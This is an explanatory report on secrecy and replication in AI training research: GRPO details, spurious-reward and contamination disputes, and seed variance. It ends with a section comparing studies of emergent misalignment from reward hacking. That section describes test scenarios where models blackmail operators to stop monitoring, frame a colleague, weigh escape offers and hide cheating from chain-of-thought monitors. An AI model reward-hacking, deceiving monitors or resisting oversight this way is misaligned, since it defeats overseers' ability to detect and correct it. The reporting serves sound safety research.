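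The concern about time for safety work applies even if nobody is malicious. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom argues that openness is mostly beneficial in the short run, since more people can use and build on the results, but that in the long run it could make the race to build very powerful AI closer. A developer with a two-year lead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, but publishing everyone's methods tends to shrink leads, and a three-month lead would be too short for that work.

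Bostrom does not conclude that secrecy is best, since openness also makes it less likely that one company or government ends up with decisive power over everyone else. He is much more favourable to openness about safety techniques than about capabilities. His argument assumes that the leader will use its lead to work on safety, but a company that is far ahead could use the time to extend its lead instead.

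Spreading methods probably affects races between developers less than spreading chips does, because Mertens and colleagues attribute so much of frontier performance to computing. Reading the same papers will not make two developers with very different numbers of chips equally capable. Between developers with similar resources, a good method could still matter a lot.

Better methods could also make limits on training harder to enforce. By a common estimate, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the computing needed for a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would fall below the draft treaty's lowest threshold in a little over four years. The drafters therefore have a reason to restrict methods even if they trust everyone who now has a large data centre.

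### Once a method is out

The work that followed DeepSeek's R1 is an example of how quickly copies multiply once a method is published. Hugging Face collected 220,000 maths problems and used R1 to write solutions to them. Another project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, took 72,000 of its 129,000 training problems mainly from that collection. If DeepSeek had withdrawn its paper and model in April 2025, all this work would have remained online, along with at least a dozen modified versions of the training code.

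Someone who is unsure whether a method is dangerous has a reason to wait, because they can still publish it next year. That reason is weaker if another group is about to publish the same method. Waiting also causes permanent losses, such as the year a doctoral student spends working without the method.

### How long others would take to find the method

Withholding a method helps only until others discover it themselves, obtain it some other way, or find an alternative that works. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 lasted roughly four months, from the preview to DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek was an unusually capable follower, and OpenAI had already revealed what kind of method to look for by announcing that large-scale reinforcement learning was behind o1. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that some web pages in V3's training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

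In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original papers to estimate how much computing each had taken, as a guide to what a rediscovery might need. Scher's eight-H100 estimate comes from this catalogue. If eight H100s were enough for about half the innovations, a well-equipped university group could make many such discoveries. The Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight much older chips.

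Barnett's figures probably make rediscovery look easier than it is. They leave out failed experiments that never reached a paper, and they often leave out later work showing that a method still helped in a large model. They also cover only pretraining. A group with eight H100s can test a good idea, but it has to think of the idea first. The computing power used to develop innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett calculates that if such trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would involve about 1,000 H100s, which far fewer groups could afford.

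Evidence also suggests that small experiments can miss the most valuable methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes they tested gave less than a twofold gain. On a logarithmic scale, two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, and both gave larger benefits in larger training runs.

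The larger of the two was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers. The other was a new rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most extra computing into bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the model and the text should grow together. The two rules give similar results in small runs but increasingly different results in larger ones, so a small group that compared them would see little reason to switch.

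These two cases have different implications for secrecy. The Transformer's advantage was already large at the scale where its inventors tested it (Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 to 50 times at about 10¹⁹ FLOP), so other researchers could have recognised its value with modest equipment. The budget rule was much harder to verify without many chips, so keeping the large-scale results secret might have delayed small developers for years. But they would have lost little by not knowing the rule, because it helps mainly in runs they could not afford. Withholding a method like this would mostly affect other large developers, who could do the experiments themselves.

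The estimates are fairly uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolated to runs about a million times larger than their smallest ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern: developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. If so, people with few chips might find methods that suit small runs once they had a reason to look. Barnett similarly expects researchers under a computing limit to shift towards methods that need less computing.

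How long one developer can delay the spread of a method also depends on how many other groups are working on the same problem. Suppose each group has a constant chance of success each month and would take two years on average by itself. If five groups work independently, the first success comes after about five months on average. One cautious developer can therefore cause only a short delay in a crowded field, because any of the others may publish. A law that bound all five would cause a much longer delay, which is the best argument for a general restriction over voluntary caution.

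The lag between open models and the frontier gives a rough idea of what secrecy already achieves. Scher suggested in June 2026, in passing and without a measurement, that knowledge in the open-source community was "perhaps several months behind the frontier". Frontier developers already withhold most of their methods, so followers stay within several months despite that secrecy. The lag would probably grow if the groups that still publish, such as DeepSeek and Ai2, had to stop, because followers also learn from each other.

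A longer lag would still not be permanent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up. It finds that proprietary methods could slow them substantially, but that they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. Scher likewise expects secrecy about algorithms and data to delay a prohibited project at first, but not to give lasting assurance that the project has not advanced. He points out that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge; an employee can explain GRPO to a new employer in ten minutes.

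### Whether the delay is worth it

Delaying publication helps only if the delay is long enough for defenders to prepare and they use it to do so. They might fix vulnerable software, test the new capability or develop safeguards, all of which is easier if they can see the method. If they can't, withholding it slows defenders as well as attackers, and the net benefit could be small or even negative.

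The case for restriction also depends heavily on which models attackers can already download. Someone who wants to misuse a reasoning model has little need for a paper on training one if a suitable model is freely available. Restricting methods while leaving comparable weights public would mostly burden researchers. The case is stronger when a method would give people a capability that no open-weight model has, or would let them cheaply add a dangerous capability to a model they already have.

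People who think AI could cause human extinction may accept losing a lot of research in exchange for even a short delay. That is a reasonable way to weigh the stakes, but it does not settle whether to restrict publication. Much alignment work also raises capability, so the lost research may include work that would have made powerful AI safe.

### Small improvements, major methods and environments

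The case for restriction is weak for a minor improvement, such as a slightly better optimizer. Others are likely to find it or something equivalent, and it would help an attacker little. Combining many such improvements may also help less than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues found that the changes they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9 times in small models, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

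A major new method is a better candidate for restriction, particularly if it took a lot of computing to validate and no other group seems close. Its developer might reasonably withhold it for a while if it gave small groups a dangerous capability. The developer would also have to say little about what the method can do, because competitors can learn a lot from an announcement, as they did from o1's. Even then, the argument supports only a delay. Nobody can predict its length well, and the developer would need to check regularly whether others had caught up.

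The case for restricting training environments depends almost entirely on what they teach. A ready-made environment can save a lot of work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites, but the sites did not publish their tests, so DeepSeek had to use a model to write new ones and then check them against correct and incorrect solutions. Withholding another set of maths or programming problems would achieve very little now that so many are public. There is a stronger case for withholding an environment that trains models to attack computer networks, because someone could use it to train an open-weight model without knowing how to build such an environment. Its developer could keep the tasks and the scoring program private and still publish the training algorithm.

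## What it takes to repeat a training experiment

Training methods are also useful to people who have no plans to build a powerful model and only want to check a published result. They can rerun the original experiment or test the same claim with a new one, and they need different information for each.

The National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines both terms for all fields of science. Reproducibility means getting "consistent computational results" with "the same input data, computational steps, methods, code, and conditions of analysis". Replicability means getting "consistent results across studies aimed at answering the same scientific question", with each study obtaining its own data. The report also defines generalizability, which is how far a result holds in other contexts. AI researchers usually call trying a method on a different model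 a replication too, although it partly tests generalizability.

Reproducing a training run requires the starting weights, the training data, the scoring program, the code and the settings, so a developer can prevent it by withholding any one of them. Replication requires only a clear claim and a method described well enough for someone else to write their own version. Secret weights and data don't prevent replication, but a vague description does. For example, OpenAI's statement that its techniques for gpt-oss resembled those for o3 gives a replicator almost nothing to work with. A legal ban could prevent replication even when every detail is in print, because repeating prohibited research would also be prohibited.

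Someone whose replication fails also needs the original details to find out why. The National Academies note that a failed replication can reveal an unknown effect or result from an ordinary mistake, and that finding out which takes time and resources. When ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers first fell short of DeepSeek's score, the cause could have been an error on either side or a setting that DeepSeek had left out.

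### The choices in one training run

*PRIOR* (2026), a study of models that use tools to answer questions about images, describes reinforcement learning runs of 32 updates, with 512 questions per update and five answers per question, or about 82,000 answers per run. Someone repeating such a run would need to know much more than its size.

Researchers repeating a training experiment would need the exact starting checkpoint, because the model's name isn't enough. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and one only 5 billion tokens later. Both were trained on the same stored answers and random rewards, yet the training affected them differently. The comparison was possible because Ai2 publishes intermediate checkpoints.

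Researchers repeating the experiment would also need the training problems and the scorer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trained a model on long arithmetic problems whose answers often run to many decimal places. The model would almost never have earned a reward if an exact match were required, so they gave partial credit for close answers. If the right answer is 10 and the model gives 10.5, an exact-match scorer returns 0 and theirs returns 0.725. Both scorers would fit a description that mentioned only rewarding accurate answers.

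Sampling settings control how the model writes its attempts. They include the number of attempts per problem, the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of each token) and the maximum length. If the maximum is too short, the model runs out of space before it answers and gets no reward, even if its reasoning was good.

The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training data. Readers need to know how many seeds the researchers tried and whether they reported all of them. Readers also need to know when training stopped and who or what decided that. If the researchers kept whichever checkpoint scored best on the test, part of its score is probably luck.

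### Inside the algorithm

Naming the algorithm also leaves many details unspecified. Even GRPO's advantage formula, which compares each answer with the others in its group, has more than one version. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, and the reward is 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. DeepSeek's version subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Some versions skip the division, which gives +0.75 and −0.25.

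A different learning rate would not cancel out the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because the standard deviation varies from problem to problem. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds on one problem and four in eight succeed on another. With the division, a success on the harder problem counts about 2.6 times as much as a success on the easier one, compared with 1.75 times without it. Two groups could both report using GRPO and still put quite different weight on hard problems.

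GRPO also "clips" updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set limit before the model writes new answers. Wu and colleagues explain that with a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 has bounds of 0.4 and 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper bound of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never stops it from rising. Clipping can therefore favour tokens the model was already likely to write.

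Many versions also include a penalty for drifting away from the original model, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The size of the penalty depends on its strength, β. If the model has become twice as likely as the original to give some answer, the penalty for that answer is β × log 2. This is about 0.07 when β is 0.1, which is small next to a reward of 1, but 0.69 when β is 1. Programs also apply the penalty in different places, so two papers could report the same β and train their models differently. Some programs subtract it from each answer's reward before calculating the advantages, while the version that Wu and colleagues used subtracts it separately.

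### Random rewards and the Qwen models

Replication can find things that reproduction can't. For example, in an experiment on random rewards, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a public set of maths problems, changing only the scorer between runs. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems on which it had scored 49.4 per cent before training.

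| What the scorer rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about maths, yet they seemed to give almost three-quarters of the benefit of correct ones. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model began to gain from random rewards only after about 100 steps, so a group that stopped training after 50 steps would have reported no effect.

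Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on general-purpose Qwen2.5 models and on six Llama and OLMo models. Rewarding wrong answers helped the general-purpose Qwen models too. In the Llama and OLMo models, rewarding wrong answers or giving rewards at random mostly left scores flat or lowered them.

Two published methods, one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer and one that trains on a single example, worked consistently when tested on Qwen models but often failed on others. Many papers on this kind of training had based claims about language models in general mainly on Qwen results. Rerunning the original code on the original model would have reproduced those results, so researchers had to try other models to find out that the claims did not hold generally.

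Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving maths problems, even when it can't run the code. It did so in 65 per cent of its answers before training and in over 90 per cent after training on spurious rewards, and its answers were much more accurate when they included code. Shao and colleagues suspected that clipping had amplified this habit. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance. In their February 2026 revision, they gave more weight to clipping and stated that the large gains do not reflect a real improvement in capability.

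The size of the gains is also in dispute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. In *Spurious Rewards*, a review of the paper, the chip company Graphcore says the starting score should have been about 64.3, not 49.4. Measured from 64.3, random rewards would have added only 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2, about twice as much. These gains are rough estimates because they combine scores from different test set-ups. The prompt alone can change this model's score by a similar amount. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that an irrelevant prompt raised it by 19.4 points without any training.

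### Test questions in the training data

Wu and colleagues proposed another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model of similar size. It reproduced no problems from a test published after the Qwen model.

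Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's earlier training data, and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers made its performance collapse. They conclude that contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, was the main cause of the earlier gains.

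The evidence for contamination is strong, but the arithmetic experiment does not isolate it as the cause, because the new problems were also a different kind of maths and needed a different scorer. Better evidence comes from Shao and colleagues' own results on the 2025 AIME competition, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards did clearly better there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test is noisy, though, because it has only 30 questions.

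Later studies have not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same signs of memorisation in a Qwen3 model but none in Llama or OLMo. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* lists three competing explanations: clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model. It describes the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

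Wu and colleagues needed only the public weights to find signs that Qwen's pretraining data contained test questions. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has not published that data, so researchers have to infer what was in it. With the data, they could search for the test questions directly and train a model without them to measure the difference.

### How much chance can change a result

Chance affects a reported score during both training and testing. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested each of nine trained models 20 times, changing only the random seed. Scores on the 2024 AIME, where one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points, varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points. The National Academies expect many computational reproductions to give nearly identical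 output, but here an attempt with the same model and settings could still fail to match the original score.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on the smaller tests. The OpenRS project had reported large gains from reinforcement learning, but in the new tests one of its models scored 28.9 on the 2024 AIME, against 28.7 for the model it started from. Among the models trained from that starting point, only DeepScaleR showed robust gains across tests. Reinforcement learning produced significant gains in models that had not already learned from R1's answers, so the results cast more doubt on many individual papers than on the method itself.

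Chance in training is harder to measure, because each new data point requires another run. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gain a researcher wants to detect, the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain) require about

*n* = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

runs of each version. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a σ of about 5 points and calculates that 16 runs are needed to defend a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. Hardly anyone does that many.

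Other experiments have varied much less from run to run. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of models that write code, reports standard deviations of about half a point for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1 point for smaller ones. In *DAGent* (2026), a study of research agents, the standard deviations stayed below 1.6 points. With a σ of 1 point, only four runs are needed to detect a 2-point gain, according to the formula. But both studies used three seeds, which give only a rough estimate of the spread. The spread can also differ within a study. In *PRIOR*, it was 0.19 points for one starting point and 1.08 for the other.

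The problem extends beyond reinforcement learning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) finds that fine-tuning runs differing only in their seed varied about twice as much as the error bars papers usually quote. Researchers therefore have to measure and report the spread in their own set-up. A published recipe helps here too, since a university group that can afford three runs can combine them with three from another group that followed the same recipe.

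### A code of openness for alignment research

These problems matter more in alignment research, because a developer might release a model based on the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for the field. Researchers would preregister their hypotheses by recording them before the experiment. They would release code, data, checkpoints and test procedures before publication, with exceptions for dangerous information. An independent team would try to refute major safety claims.

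Preregistration would deal with several of the choices above. A team that has committed to ten seeds and 300 steps can't quietly report its best three seeds at step 220. Preregistration would not help with a choice nobody thinks to question, such as testing only Qwen models.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers to find out how common such practices are. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, and only one met his standard for transparency. The sample is small, and he did all the coding himself. His measure probably also understates how much checking takes place, because a paper can't cite later replications. Still, if independent checks were common in the field, at least one of the ten papers would probably have mentioned one.

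People can test many claims without full release. Hochlehnert and colleagues needed only finished models to find that many reported gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Shao and colleagues applied two methods to other models and showed that the methods failed to generalise, without needing Qwen's pretraining data. Access to the model and the test is often enough to check a claim about how a finished model behaves, and a precise description of a method may be enough to check a general claim about it.

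The objection is much weaker for claims about why training produced a particular behaviour. Testing such a claim usually means changing one part of the training and keeping the rest the same, which requires the rest of the recipe. Researchers have been arguing about random rewards for more than a year without access to Qwen's data. The same difficulty affects alignment experiments, including the disputed ones on whether reward hacking makes models broadly misaligned.

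Navaie accepts much of the objection. His code sets few requirements for exploratory work and the most for research used to justify deploying a model. It also lets researchers redact sensitive material, share it only with approved outsiders or release it later. He compares this with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. The comparison works less well for research on training methods, because the method is often what is being tested.

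Under the code, researchers could not decide alone what to withhold. A committee with at least one independent safety reviewer and one outside expert would record who could misuse the material, how much harm that might do and whether a milder restriction would be enough. It would also set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision and publish a short notice with its members' names. Anyone could challenge the restriction, and a second committee with at least half new members would review it.

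This procedure would make it harder to disguise commercial secrecy as caution, because the committee would have to describe a plausible misuse. How it would handle a company that openly gives a commercial reason is less clear, since Navaie considers commercial confidentiality legitimate but the committee's form covers only misuse. On proprietary subjects, companies could use their own safety teams instead of the outside expert, although important safety claims would still need a named external reviewer. A small university group could struggle to find two qualified outsiders for each decision.

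Preregistration takes less work than full release and is easier to combine with secrecy. A detailed plan could reveal a new method, but researchers could keep the plan private and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the document. Readers could later confirm that the plan had not changed, though nobody outside the team could criticise it before the experiment.

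## A disputed result: does reward hacking make models broadly misaligned?

On November 21, 2025, Anthropic released *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), a paper about models that learned to reward-hack in coding tasks, passing the tests without solving the problems. The paper reported that these models also became deceptive and hostile to oversight in situations unrelated to coding. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow fault.

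The result matters to anyone who trains models with reinforcement learning, because scoring programs often have flaws and models often find them. Three other teams have since run similar experiments on open-weight models. One found a lot of broader misalignment, one found some and one found almost none. Nobody has yet explained the difference, partly because Anthropic's model and environments are private.

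### Anthropic's experiment

According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, 21 people worked on the paper, including some from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They took a pretrained model and trained it further in coding environments from Anthropic's production training, the training behind the models it sells. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover the hacks unaided. The researchers therefore told the model about the hacks, in some runs by describing them in each task's instructions and in others by first training it on invented articles, papers and blog posts that mentioned them, a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning.

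The team then gave the trained models six tests of broader misalignment. In one, the model learns that its operators are about to install a system for detecting misaligned behaviour, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop them. In another, the model assists a trading firm and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. In a third, hackers send a coded message offering to free the model if it gives them secret access to a system. CyberScoop describes a case where the model turned the hackers down, but only after weighing the chance to escape its safety constraints against the risk of getting caught.

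Yudelson and Ivanov describe the misalignment in Anthropic's paper as strong and consistent across all the tests. They also list three remedies that worked for Anthropic: preventing the hacking, giving the model varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to hack but doesn't become misaligned elsewhere. One explanation is that training a model to do something it treats as wrong teaches it to act like a bad model in general, and that the prompt stops it from treating the hacking as wrong.

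### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, wanted to study how reward hacking leads to broader misalignment, but first needed to know whether the result held outside Anthropic. Its researchers could use the Anthropic paper's prompts, list of hacks and six tests, as well as Anthropic's public code for generating synthetic documents. They did not have Claude's weights, the training environments or the details of Anthropic's post-training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) call this lack of information a blocker for their follow-up work. They decided to rebuild the whole experiment from publicly available components.

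The team trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of gpt-oss. They chose Olmo because Ai2 publishes checkpoints from every training stage, which let them add the synthetic documents before post-training, as Anthropic had. The tasks were competitive programming problems, filtered so that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5 per cent of them. The team left three flaws in the scoring, so the same three hacks worked on every problem. In the prompted runs, they described the hacks in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In the document runs, they trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, gave it a short stage of instruction training and then trained it on the tasks with no mention of hacks.

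All four models learned to hack in the prompted runs, at most settings of the KL penalty (for drifting from the original model). In the document runs, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither gpt-oss model did. The table gives misalignment rates for the prompted runs that the team singled out as the most misaligned, and for every document run in which the model learned to hack.

| Run | Disrupts monitoring (%) | Frames a colleague (%) | Aggregate score (%) |
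|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B, no penalty | 1 | 18 | 4.0 |
| Prompted, Olmo 7B, β = 0.02 | 2 | 18 | 4.3 |
| Prompted, gpt-oss-20b, no penalty | 18 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B, no penalty | 7 | 27 | 6.4 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, first run | 4 | 65 | 12.8 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, second run | 10 | 39 | 10.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, first run | 9 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, second run | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |

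Most of the misalignment appeared in the two tests shown. On the other two tests, which ask the model general questions, no run in the table exceeded 7.5 per cent. The two Olmo 7B document runs differed only in their random seed, yet one framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials and the other in 39 per cent.

The aggregate scores are probably too low. Golechha and colleagues dropped two of Anthropic's six tests, one because it counted evasive answers as misaligned and the other because it required the model to decode a cipher, which most open models can't do. But each aggregate in the table equals the sum of the four remaining rates divided by six, so the dropped tests seem to count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise every score by half, and the highest would be about 19 per cent instead of 12.8. The results would still be uneven. Anyone can make this correction because the team published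 the separate rates.

A model might also become more misaligned during training for reasons unrelated to hacking. To check, the team repeated some runs with the flaws that allowed hacking removed. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned after the document runs than after these repeat runs. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker despite its higher score, because that model also became more misaligned when it couldn't hack.

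Golechha and colleagues also changed how the tests were graded. Anthropic's graders sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misaligned, which is a bigger problem with small models, so the team replaced them with a stricter grader that flags only clear bad intent. This was sensible, but it means their rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

### The penalty and the hidden reasoning

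The replication also produced a result not described in the Anthropic paper. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo without a KL penalty, the model usually wrote about the hack in its chain of thought before using it. With the penalty, it tended to write an honest-looking attempt at the problem and then hack anyway, so someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed much of the cheating.

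The evidence for this in the first post was a few pairs of runs. In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI repeated the comparison with three seeds of Olmo 32B and got the same result each time. The researchers also trained a Qwen model once with the penalty and once without it. Even without the penalty, about 70 per cent of the model's reasoning was unfaithful, meaning that it did not match what the model went on to do. With the penalty, nearly all of it was unfaithful.

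Their explanation is that the original model would almost never write about cheating, so the penalty penalizes such text heavily. If the model can carry out a hack without first writing about it, the text earns no extra reward, and the penalty pushes the reasoning back towards ordinary problem-solving. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the final code, not the reasoning, unfaithful reasoning fell by about half. This fits the explanation but leaves the other half unexplained.

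Models that hacked with faithful reasoning had roughly three times the misalignment rate of those that hid it. If this holds up, developers may have to choose between a model that is easier to monitor and one that becomes less misaligned from the same hacks. UK AISI could not tell whether the effect occurs in commercial models, because it is not publicly known whether frontier developers use such penalties. It suggests that companies that claim not to train on the chain of thought should also disclose indirect pressures of this kind.

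### A study that found hacking but almost no misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and gpt-oss-120b on a much wider range of coding environments. They adapted some from existing software tasks, making them easier to cheat on, and built others themselves. No single hack was supposed to work everywhere, so that a model could not just memorise a few tricks. They used no synthetic documents or KL penalty, and let the models find the hacks on their own.

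Both models learned to hack, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. They also cheated more than the untrained models in environments outside their training, including a chess test, though they tended to give up after trying the first exploit they came up with.

But the models did not become misaligned in other ways. Yudelson and Ivanov ran Anthropic's six tests before and after training and got scores of about zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, as it had before training. They also found nothing in a separate set of automated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. They then tried to cause misalignment by adding a prompt partway through training that called hacking unsafe and unacceptable. The models briefly stopped hacking, then resumed, and their scores on the misalignment tests barely changed.

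These models can become misaligned under other kinds of training. Both showed emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code, a method used on other models in an earlier study. The models may still be less prone to emergent misalignment in RL.

### Too many differences at once

| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | Olmo 3 and gpt-oss | Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b |
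| Size in parameters | Undisclosed | 7 to 120 billion | 120 billion and about 1 trillion |
| Environments | Production coding tasks | Programming problems with three hacks | Varied coding tasks with many hacks |
| Synthetic documents | In some runs | In some runs | None |
| KL penalty | Not public | None in document runs; varied in prompted runs | None |
| Broader misalignment | Strong and consistent | Uneven | Almost none |

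Any of the differences in the first five rows could explain the difference in the last one. Three experiments can't separate five possible causes, especially when the causes change together from one experiment to the next. The table also leaves out differences in the training algorithm, the grading of the tests and the stages of training before RL.

The results rule out some simple explanations. A KL penalty can't be the whole reason for weak results, since Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty and found the least misalignment. Faithful reasoning doesn't always lead to misalignment, since gpt-oss-120b openly discussed cheating and stayed well behaved on everything else. Model size doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because Kimi is much larger than the Olmo models.

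The two open replications also conflict less than they first appear to, because both found almost no extra misalignment in gpt-oss-120b, the only model they have in common. Golechha and colleagues found little in it after the prompted runs, and it never learned to hack in the document runs. In another set of runs, where they accidentally combined documents and prompts, its misalignment score fell. Most of the misalignment they found was in the Olmo models, which Yudelson and Ivanov did not train.

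The choice of model could therefore matter a lot. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* provides some separate evidence, since fine-tuning on the same set of hacks affected two model families differently. The gpt-oss models then used new hacks more often whether or not they were asked to hack, while the Qwen models did so only when asked. It's hard to say what differs between the families because much of their training is undisclosed. Even replications that use downloadable models therefore depend partly on undisclosed training.

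Synthetic documents are another plausible cause. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that reading about reward hacking may teach a model to think of it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. A model that discovers hacks only during training might learn them as useful tricks. But both Anthropic and UK AISI also found some misalignment in runs that used prompts instead of documents, so documents can't be essential. Telling the model about the hacks in some way may be enough.

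Failed attempts may also be missing from the published record. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post claimed that several private attempts to produce the effect with RL had failed and gone unpublished. The claim can't be verified, but researchers tend to publish striking results more readily than null ones.

### A later result from a small open experiment

A fourth study, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026), made the effect look more general. It trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The instructions hinted at the available hacks, and training took only 24 steps. Models that learned to hack became broadly misaligned, and the others did not. Inoculation prompting also worked, in that models that received it still hacked but scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had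 not learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before RL with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model agreed with the documents when asked, but after RL it was more misaligned than the models without them. Its four runs had combined misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs that used only hints. A gap this clear would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

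This makes it less likely that the effect depends on something specific to Claude or Anthropic's production environments. It also supports the view that documents matter. Jose and Stastny suspect that their documents strengthened a link between hacking and bad behaviour that the model had presumably learned in pretraining.

Jose and Stastny's results do not settle why UK AISI's were weaker, because they used a different model, different problems and a different mix of misalignment tests, so the scores are not comparable. They also disagree with Golechha and colleagues about inoculation prompting. Golechha and colleagues tried it on Olmo 7B, with one run for each wording of the prompt, and saw the most misalignment in some of the runs that used it. Those runs had a KL penalty, which may have reduced misalignment in all of them and left little for the prompt to prevent. Jose and Stastny's five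 runs per condition are stronger evidence, but they cover only one model.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training, so its effectiveness matters in practice. They found that the method can leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. In several fine-tuning experiments, inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but badly when the instructions resembled the inoculation prompt, even if those instructions were harmless. Conditions closer to Anthropic's training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

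The same study is a reason to be careful with null results such as Yudelson and Ivanov's. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. A model can therefore appear aligned until a test prompt resembles its training data. Yudelson and Ivanov's result may well hold, because Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning rather than RL, and Yudelson and Ivanov's tests included some realistic tasks. To find out, someone would need to repeat those tests with cues from the training prompts. Outsiders can't choose such cues for a commercial model unless they know roughly how it was trained.

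### The two-by-two experiment

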